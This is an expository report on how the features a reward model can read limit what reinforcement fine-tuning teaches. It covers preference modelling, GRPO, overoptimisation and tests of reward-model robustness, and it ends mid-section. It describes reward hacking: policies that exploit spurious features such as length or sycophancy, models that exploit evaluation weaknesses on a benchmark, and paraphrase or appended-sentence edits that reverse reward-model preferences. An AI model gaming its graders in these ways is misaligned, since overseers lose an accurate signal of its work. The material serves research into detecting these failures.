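# How the features a reward model can read constrain what reinforcement fine-tuning learns

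## Reward models, policy training and the question

Reinforcement fine-tuning is one of the last stages in building a language model. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between answers.

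OpenAI's InstructGPT models established the training procedure that later models followed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps: supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on human rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In the last step, the language model receives the labellers' preferences as a single score for each answer.

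That bottleneck suggests that training can teach only what the reward model can read. If the score stays the same when an answer becomes more honest, no amount of training against that score should make the policy more honest. Parts of this claim are nearly tautological, but others are empirical and matter to anyone who relies on such training to remove bad behaviour.

Training recipes have grown more complicated since 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through November 2026) describes developers who train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then merge them into one. Kimi K3 combines nine such specialists. The merging step trains the final model to match the specialists' token probabilities, so the claim applies directly only to the reinforcement learning stages.

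### From a human choice to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. A user asks who the South African president is. One answer consists of the words "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The user preferred the second. (Two different models wrote these answers. In RLHF a developer more often samples both from the model in training, or from an earlier version of it.)

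The second answer is correct and the first is out of date. But the second is also longer, more cautious and more polite, and a bare comparison records only which answer was preferred.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the answers, and r(x, y) for an answer's score. Then

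P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the dataset. Suppose an untrained reward model gives the Zuma answer 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer, which the user chose, 0.2. The model then gives the Ramaphosa answer about a 43% chance of being chosen, and the next training step narrows the Zuma answer's lead.

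The preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were not trained on with just under 70% accuracy.

As for the network itself, developers normally start from a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and attach a small score head that outputs one number. The reward model therefore has the form

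r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)),

where φ, the representation, is the vector of numbers by which the network describes the prompt and answer, and g is the score head. Often φ is the network's last internal state at the final token. Liu and colleagues list its size for several models: 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. If g is linear, with a vector of weights η, the score is the product η·φ(x, y), and the difference between two scores is η·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]. With φ held fixed, fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between representations.

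In practice, training adjusts the whole network, including φ, so nobody chooses its features by hand or knows in advance what they will be. But φ still limits what the reward model can distinguish, because two answers with the same φ must receive the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) builds its analysis on this point.

### From scores to a changed policy

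Once the reward model exists, developers turn to the language model that they want to improve. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning this is the policy, π: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The usual aim is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and π_ref is the policy at the start of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers that the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. An answer ten times likelier than before adds a cost of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it go further in search of reward.

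The algorithm that makes the adjustment uses each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

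InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs an additional network to estimate the average. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant without this network, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses the group's mean score instead. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −1.0, the mean is 0.1, and subtracting it leaves 1.1, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.1. GRPO divides these by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.81, to get advantages of roughly 1.36, 0.37, −0.37 and −1.36. With one score per answer, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, regardless of which tokens affected the score.

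GRPO originally included a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty.

The score used in the update need not come from a reward model. A second language model can act as judge, sometimes using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's question, with items ranging from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to a sense of intrigue. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run tests. The term "grader" covers all of these. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes them all as lossy compression because each maps many different behaviours to the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument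 can score the same. The form g(φ) also fits these graders fairly well. For a program that compares the last line of a solution with the correct number, φ is that last line and includes none of the reasoning above it.

### Reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training uses. The true reward is the score that would express what the developers want, and nobody can compute it directly. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when training shifts the policy towards answers that raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, uses the term more broadly to include under-investment in qualities that nobody measures.

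Under the narrower definition, the score typically rises with a spurious feature that it should ignore, such as length. The wider definition also covers cases where the score fails to rise with something that should count. A developer who finds that answers have become long and careless may be seeing both faults.

The problem persists with newer kinds of grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models multi-step tasks with tools and counted how often they exploited weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the work. The rates were 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only one pair of models from one family.

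In an older, classic measurement, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when optimisation against a learned reward goes on too long. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its scores to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on them, and then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

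For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early: at any given distance from the start, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

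*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported over-optimisation in methods that do not use a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

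Curves like these show how far proxy and gold scores diverge, but not which features of the answers caused the divergence.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Researchers use the word for three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another in the middle of an argument.

In its plainest sense, a feature is a property of the text, such as an answer's length, its correctness, or whether it flatters the user. Wang and colleagues use the word this way when they describe feature-level exploitation, in which a policy amplifies verbosity or sycophancy because these correlate with high scores. In this report, a trait is any such property whose frequency one can track during training.

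Inside the reward model, a feature is a direction in φ. For a vector w with as many entries as φ, the product w·φ(x, y) gives one number per answer. If that number is reliably high for answers that hedge and low for answers that do not, w is a hedging direction. Researchers look for such directions with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. A direction can exist in φ without affecting the score. With a linear score head, this happens whenever η·w = 0, because moving φ along w then does not change η·φ.

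The policy has its own activations, and directions in them are features in the third sense. One such direction might track whether the policy's answer about the president is a guess. The standard reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it can detect a guess only to the extent that the wording reveals it.

A readable feature is a property of an answer for which changing it alone changes the reward model's score. Whether a property is readable depends on both φ and g. For correctness to be readable in the South African example, the reward model must carry the information that Ramaphosa, not Zuma, was the right answer. A reward model without that information could still fit the user's choice by giving longer answers higher scores.

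### The claim as an argument

Spelled out, the claim that training can teach only what the reward can read rests on two premises.

1. The reward depends on an answer only through φ.
2. Training depends on an answer's quality only through the reward.

Conclusion: training cannot select between answers that φ does not separate.

The second premise includes the word "quality" because an update also depends on factors that do not measure how good the answer is. These include which tokens the answer contains, how probable they already were under the policy, and the KL penalty, which depends on the distance from the starting policy.

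Even if training cannot select between two answers, it may still change how often the policy gives each of them. A trait that does not affect the reward might become more or less common for some other reason, and the policy would then have learned something that the reward model could not read.

The next two sections cover the first premise, explaining when two answers count as the same for a reward model and how much of what φ encodes the score head uses. The two after those cover the second premise, explaining how differences in reward change behaviour and what happens to behaviour that does not affect the reward. The report then turns to rare and subtle behaviour, which make the conclusion harder to apply in practice. A grader may be able to separate the answers in principle, but training may almost never sample the bad one, or the score may separate them unreliably. The report then returns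 to the first premise to discuss attempts to change what the reward depends on by removing or adding features.

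## Answers the reward model cannot tell apart

Two answers with the same features φ get the same score, whatever the score head g. Retraining the head, enlarging it or collecting more comparisons cannot change this while φ stays fixed.

An equal-score set is all the answers to a given prompt that receive the same score. Answers with the same features φ are always in the same set, but the head can also give the same score to answers with different φ. Retraining the head can separate two answers only if their φ differs. Otherwise, φ itself has to change.

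Sets of answers with equal scores are easy to find when the grader is a program. A program that checks only the final number gives the same score to a sound solution and to one where two mistakes cancel out. Similarly, a neural reward model that cuts off long answers gives the same score to any two answers that differ only after the cutoff.

A weaker limit applies when the two representations are close but not equal. If the slope of g never exceeds L, then

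|g(φ₁) − g(φ₂)| ≤ L · ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖.

With a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector, ‖η‖. If ‖η‖ is 2 and two answers lie 0.05 apart, their scores can differ by at most 0.1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the model gives the better answer at most a 52.5% chance of being preferred. A 90% chance requires a score difference of about 2.2, and so a weight vector at least 22 times as long. A longer vector would also magnify other small differences along the same direction, including noise. *TIDE* (2026) argues similarly that if a feed-forward layer in a language model is steep enough to separate two nearly identical token representations, it will destabilise the processing of other inputs.

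### A three-answer example

A small example that can be worked by hand shows the harm ties can do. Suppose a prompt has three equally common answers, each with two binary features. The first feature is 1 if the tone is formal, and the second is 1 if the answer is a bulleted list. Answer A = (1, 0) is formal prose, B = (0, 1) is a casual list, and C = (1, 1) is a formal list. People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

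Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

Suppose first that φ contains only the tone bit. A and C then have the same φ, so the model has to predict a 1/2 chance that people prefer A to C, when the truth is 1/3. The model fits best when it also gives B the same score, even though B has a different φ. B loses to A two-thirds of the time and beats C two-thirds of the time, and since the model cannot distinguish A from C, it can only fit B's average win rate against them, which is 1/2.

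Now let φ contain both bits, so that the reward model can tell all three answers apart. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference of two-thirds corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score log 2 higher than B, B log 2 higher than C, and C log 2 higher than A. These differences add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero, so no set of scores can match all three preferences. By symmetry, the best fit is again to give all three answers the same score.

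The scores are therefore the same with one bit as with two. The second bit lets the model distinguish A from C, which it cannot do with one, but the annotators' disagreements cancel out. Conflicting preferences can produce an equal-score set even when φ separates every answer in it, and adding more features to φ would not break the tie.

### Splitting the loss

The general result is an exact formula for a reward model's excess loss, meaning how far its training loss lies above the lowest possible value. A model would reach that value by predicting the true preference probability for every pair. Write p for the true probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, and p_φ for the average of p over all pairs that look the same as (y₁, y₂) through φ. For any score head, Dong and colleagues prove that

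excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Here KL compares two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. The average of KL(p ‖ p_φ) is the embedding loss, the error from treating different pairs as the same. It depends only on φ, so no head can reduce it. The other average, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score per answer reproduces the preferences still visible through φ.

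In the three-answer example, each pair of different answers contributes KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2), or about 0.057, whether φ contains one bit or both. This is all embedding loss with one bit and all agreement cost with both.

To compare representations of different sizes, the paper assumes that if φ separates two answers at size d, it still separates them at size d + 1. Under this monotonicity assumption, the mean squared gap between p and p_φ never increases as φ grows. But a finer φ can expose preference cycles that a coarser one averaged away. A φ that is identical for every answer exposes no cycles, because every visible preference is then 1/2. The paper calls the result a tradeoff between representation and rationalizability, where preferences are rationalizable if a single score can reproduce them.

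When representations are nested, the head is unrestricted and the fit is perfect, the lowest achievable loss never rises as φ grows. A larger φ allows every scoring rule that the smaller one allowed, because the head can ignore the extra features. The agreement cost may rise, but never by more than the embedding loss falls, so the tradeoff between them is never a reason to use fewer features. If the total rises at larger sizes, the cause is something other than this tradeoff, such as a restricted head, incomplete fitting or overfitting to a small sample.

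Besides synthetic data, Dong and colleagues used Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They represented each joke, sushi type or dialogue response with a pretrained sentence encoder, varied the size of φ, grouped items by φ, and fitted one score per group by gradient descent. As φ grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If the groups were nested, the preferences alone cannot explain that minimum, and the fitting procedure probably contributed to it. They also report similar curves for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy in those runs was fixed in advance, so the total was not being minimised.

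### Training φ and the head together

Developers normally train φ along with the head, which might produce a good φ automatically. Dong and colleagues analyse a simplified, repeated process. Each round fits a reward model to pairs of answers from the current distribution, then multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its score.

If φ is held fixed during the reweighting, the change in the squared embedding error equals a covariance. This covariance is positive if the pairs that φ distinguishes least well become more common in that round. So if the reward model gives high scores to answers it cannot tell apart, the next round will contain more of them, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. In a ten-round simulation on synthetic data, embedding error and total loss both grew, while agreement cost rose or fell depending on the size of φ.

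They also prove that the process can stop changing only when all the remaining answers have the same score, so the reward no longer ranks them. This result is less worrying for ordinary RLHF because it depends on each round starting from the distribution the previous round produced. With a KL penalty towards a fixed π_ref, the policy can settle while its answers still have different scores, because the penalty eventually balances the reward.

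### How much cycles matter

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can rank every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A Bradley-Terry model must also match the size of each majority. If people prefer A to B two-thirds of the time and B to C two-thirds of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 80% of the time. If the real figure is 67%, there is no cycle and scores can still rank the answers as the majority does, but no Bradley-Terry scores can match all three majorities exactly.

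Cycles are very likely to exist somewhere, because a language model can produce an astronomical number of answers to any prompt. The same paper studies at least three labellers who each rank all the answers according to the Luce model, picking answers one at a time with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. However, a single cycle is enough to satisfy the theorem, and it might consist of three answers that no policy ever gives, so the result does not show that reward models are hopeless. The agreement cost is a more useful measure because it counts pairs of answers in proportion to how often they occur.

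The limit comes from scoring each answer with a single number. A model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people prefer can represent a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback uses such a model and trains two policies against each other, each to produce the preferred answer. For the three answers above, the solution is to give each a third of the time. More generally, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the solution mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats every other by a majority.

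### Do real models give two answers the same φ?

A standard transformer language model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same final-token vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of this is zero. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the vectors match, and the paper shows that a finite number of gradient descent steps does not move them into it.

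They also looked for collisions directly. They compared 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, making about 5 billion comparisons, and found none. The smallest distance between final-layer vectors was 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 in Mistral-7B, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. In two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. These tests used language models, but reward models usually start out as language models and the Bradley-Terry loss is just as smooth, so fine-tuning seems unlikely to create exact ties.

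If φ is different for every answer, then p_φ equals p and the embedding loss is exactly zero. The formula would then give a typical neural reward model zero loss from missing information, however poorly its scores tracked honesty or correctness. The synthetic experiments avoid this problem because they use short binary codes, each shared by many answers. When φ has thousands of continuous entries, the strict limit excludes almost nothing, and most of the constraint comes from the approximate limit.

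*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the final vectors of sequences that differ only at the end get closer and closer as the sequences get longer. Eventually the difference is too small for the computer's number format to record, so the two texts have the same φ in practice. The paper also reports measurements of this kind of collapse in Gemma 7B. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the theory beyond the special case of a repeated last token. It cites earlier work linking the same kind of continuity to trouble with tasks where a small change in the input flips the correct output, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones.

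These findings are compatible with the collision tests, because random samples of text contain few pairs as similar as those a reward model has to compare during training. A text from Wikipedia and one from a code repository differ almost everywhere, whereas a policy's answers to one prompt can share most of their wording, and two long proofs may differ by one sign.

### Close pairs learn slowly

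Training can also make close answers hard to separate. In *When Distance Distracts* (2025), Xie, Bai and colleagues work out how much a single comparison changes a reward model. For a linear score head, the size of the update to the weights is

[1 − σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))] · ‖φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)‖.

The factor in square brackets is the prediction error. The other factor is the distance between the two answers' representations, which doesn't depend on whether the model ranked them correctly. Suppose the model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher in each of two pairs, so the prediction error is 0.73 for both. If the representations are 10 apart in one pair and 0.1 apart in the other, the updates have sizes 7.3 and 0.073. For the rest of the network, the paper derives an upper bound that scales in the same way.

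In RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons for reward models, this most affects reasoning pairs, which lie closest together and produce the weakest updates. One of the paper's examples pairs correct code with a nearly identical version that contains a logical error. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, tend to lie far apart.

Xie and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance with a method called NormBT, which gives a pair more weight the closer its representations are. They trained two base models on two datasets, with and without NormBT. In all four settings, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points and average accuracy by 1 to 2. Accuracy fell in some other categories. On chat pairs, for example, it fell from 86.0% to 83.8% with Llama-3.2-3B and one of the datasets.

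The base models and the data were the same in each comparison, so ordinary training had failed to learn some distinctions that the network could learn. When a reward model gives a correct answer and a subtly wrong one nearly the same score, the cause may be a weak training signal, so the similar scores don't show that the model is unable to learn the difference.

### Preference loss and the trained policy

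A reward model can fit people's choices well and still lead to a bad policy, because the excess loss is an average over the comparisons in a dataset. Suppose φ cannot separate honest answers from a certain kind of dishonest answer, and only one comparison in a thousand depends on the difference. Even if people always prefer the honest answer in those comparisons, scoring the two equally adds only 0.0007 to the average loss. During training, a policy might give that kind of dishonest answer much more often than it appears in the dataset, and the loss on the original data would not reflect this.

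In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy. This happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards answers that were uncommon in the data. But they also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret.

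Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one, if the accurate model gives almost equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy benchmarks count a near-tie in the right order as a success, even though it gives the policy very little to learn from.

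## Features that are encoded, features that are used, and how to measure them

Even when φ differs between two answers, the score head's output may not depend on that difference, or may depend on it for a bad reason. Any property of an answer falls into one of four cases, which the question about South Africa's president illustrates.

| Case | Does φ encode the property? | Does the score depend on it? | Example |
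|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | No | The reward model has no information about who the president is. |
| Unused | Yes | No | It has the information, but either name gets the same score. |
| Legitimate | Yes | Yes, because the property makes answers better | The score rises when the answer names the right person. |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes, because the property accompanied good answers in the comparison data | The score rises with length, because the better answers were longer. |

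A reward model can read both legitimate and spurious features, so a policy can earn reward from either. If a developer wants the reward to depend on a property, retraining the head alone can give weight to a feature that is encoded but unused, but not to one that the model doesn't encode.

The same feature can be legitimate for one prompt and spurious for another. Extra length, for example, may improve a tutorial but spoil the answer to a yes-or-no question. "Absent" is also a looser term than the table suggests. Transformers almost never give two texts exactly the same φ, so some trace of nearly every property survives. In practice, a feature counts as absent when no reasonably simple function of φ recovers it.

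### Features that always occur together

Suppose that in every comparison the chosen answer is correct and long, and the rejected answer is incorrect and short. Let φ have one entry for correctness and one for length, each equal to 1 or 0, with weights η_c and η_l. The chosen answer's reward is higher by η_c + η_l in every pair. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give a difference of 2, so they have the same training loss and the same accuracy on new pairs of this kind, and collecting more such pairs can't distinguish them. But if the policy produces a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, the weights (2, 0) score the correct answer 2 higher, while (0, 2) score it 2 lower.

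If the weights on length and correctness both start at zero, gradient descent changes each in proportion to how much its entry in φ differs between the two answers. Suppose φ records length three times as strongly as correctness, so that the length entry differs by 3 and the correctness entry by 1. The weight on length becomes three times as large and multiplies a difference three times as large, so length accounts for nine tenths of the preferred answer's lead in reward. This split depends on how φ represents the two properties, not on why people preferred the answers.

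Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early systematic account of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. Their experiments used simulated robot arms that reach for a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and compared how often each succeeded.

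| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so the fault was in the reward, not the optimisation. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, where the signed and absolute distances to the mouth rise and fall together. The reward model relied on the signed distance, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

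The reaching task shows that the two features can differ. Joint speed was only slightly correlated with the true reward in the data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. But the policy could make the arm spin far faster than in any training example, and at those speeds even a small weight produced a high score.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe reward confusion as causal confusion during reward learning. They distinguish it from cases where the agent itself learns the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The reward was correct, so fixing the reward model would not have prevented the mistake.

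Real preference datasets usually contain some pairs that separate the features, such as pairs where people chose the shorter answer. These pairs could correct the weights, but a large network can also memorise them one by one. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested for memorisation by training a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on each of 25 random subsets of PRISM, the source of the South African example. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other 5. They then compared how much probability the models gave to the human choice when they had trained on the pair and when they had not.

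When people had chosen the longer or more compliant answer, the models tended to predict the choice without training on that pair. They relied more on memorisation when people had chosen a simpler answer or a refusal. Many of the pairs that the models got right only after training on them had very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. For new pairs, the models applied the general rule that longer and more compliant answers are better.

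### Telling absent features from unused ones

Tien and colleagues also created an absent feature on purpose. In the feeding task, they hid the food from the reward model but left it information about the spoon's position. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4%, compared with 97% when the reward model had the full information. A policy that lacked information about the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The policy could learn to keep the food on the spoon without observing the food, as long as the reward depended on it.

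Scratching was harder to classify. The reward model's inputs included the contact position, the previous contact position and the force, which together defined a successful scratch. The policy still failed with more data, a larger network, noise-free preferences and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network had not combined the original inputs into a feature it could use to compute the score.

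Probes, small classifiers trained on activations, test directly whether φ encodes a property. High accuracy on new answers shows that φ encodes the property, but not that the score depends on it.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained a two-layer classifier to detect whether a pair of answers had been reworded in a way that reversed the reward model's preference. The classifier's input was the difference between the two answers' activations at the twelfth layer of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over each answer's tokens. The classifier was right 50.9% of the time, close to guessing.

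They then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a much longer vector with few non-zero entries. The same kind of classifier, trained on averages of these sparse features, was right 94.6% of the time. The autoencoder received only the activations, so the activations must already have contained the information. The earlier classifier missed it either because the activations were averaged first or because the classifier itself was too limited.

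### Editing the text

A controlled edit directly tests whether a reward model can read a property of an answer, by changing only that property and comparing the scores before and after. If the score doesn't change, the model may not encode the property, or may encode it without using it. A successful probe would suggest the latter.

It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. Adding a source, for example, also makes the answer longer and more formal. Researchers therefore often compare edits that should affect the reward model's score with edits that should not.

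Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did this with two process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They asked GPT-4o to rephrase solutions or change their wordiness without affecting the reasoning. For the vast majority of solutions, both models' scores moved by less than 0.1. The researchers then made two edits that should have lowered the scores:

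- **Attaching the solution to an unrelated question.** Scores from Skywork's 7B model typically fell by about 0.8. Scores from Qwen's 7B model mostly stayed high.
- **Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning.** Many of Qwen's scores fell by the full 1.0, but many others hardly moved. Skywork's scores fell by varying amounts, and generally by less.

So Skywork's model can detect whether a solution fits its question, while Qwen's largely cannot. This may be because Qwen's model learned to locate the first wrong step, and a solution to a different problem may contain none. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that both models mainly detect fluent reasoning. The edits support the narrower conclusion that each model misses some logical errors and that the two miss different ones.

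General reward models seem less stable under harmless edits. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 of them with ten kinds of edit. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five changed the answers, for example by substituting synonyms, adding formatting or translating them. For each pair of answers, the researchers measured the reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability it gave the better answer. They divided the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops, and tested whether the average drop was larger than chance would produce.

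They report that 21 of the 26 models failed to remain reliable under both kinds of edit on chat prompts. The counts in their detailed results differ slightly, with 22 models showing a significant drop for at least one edit and 15 showing drops for both prompt and answer edits. Translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and longer answers in only four. Scores for mathematics and code were more stable than those for chat and safety.

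Zang and colleagues also checked whether this instability affects policies. They picked five reward models with small drops in confidence and five with large ones, and used each to train one policy on clean data and another on perturbed data. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The larger a reward model's drop in confidence, the worse its perturbed policy did against its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This correlation is strong, but it comes from only ten reward models, and choosing them from opposite ends of the range tends to inflate it.

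### Do preferences survive paraphrase?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found much more stability. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of good answers, only one of which in each pair meets a particular user's stated needs. When a language model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Classifiers that used only function words or simple measures of style picked the better answer at most 65% of the time, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the reward models were responding to meaning.

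The style result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward models were only 60% to 68% accurate in this test. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark. The paraphrase result is better evidence, although paraphrasing may preserve other superficial properties, such as length.

Three of these studies test Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and its apparent robustness to rewording differs among them. Its accuracy went from 62.0% to 62.8% under Ma and colleagues' paraphrases. Its confidence fell by 0.449 standard deviations under Zang and colleagues' synonym edits, one of the larger drops in that column. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, rewording reversed 41.0% of the preferences it had originally got right on a set of harmlessness comparisons.

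The datasets and the measurements both differ. A change in accuracy shows only the net result. A gain of 0.8 points on 2,830 pairs is about 23 more correct answers, which could mean that 23 preferences changed from wrong to right, or that 323 did while 300 changed from right to wrong. Confidence in a preference can also fall from 95% to 70% without changing accuracy.

The 41.0% figure is how often a deliberate search found a paraphrase that reversed the reward model's preference. The researchers used the reward model's gradients to find the words that most affected its scores, asked GPT-4o to reword the answers at those places, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds or until the preference reversed. Ordinary paraphrases would reverse far fewer preferences. Whether the 41.0% figure or the lower rate for ordinary paraphrases matters more for reinforcement learning depends on how hard the policy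 searches for high-scoring wording.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also reports a cruder test that added a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. These additions reversed 36.0% of the same model's correct preferences on the harmlessness comparisons and 85.0% on factual questions. However, a warning that an answer may be misleading is a claim about its content, so a reader might reasonably consider it too.

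### Regressing scores on labelled features

Edits show what happens to particular answers. To estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature across a whole dataset, researchers can label many answers for many features and fit a regression:

score = baseline for the pair + Σ β_k · (1 if feature k is present, otherwise 0) + error.

Each coefficient β_k estimates how much higher the score is when the feature is present and the other labelled features stay the same.

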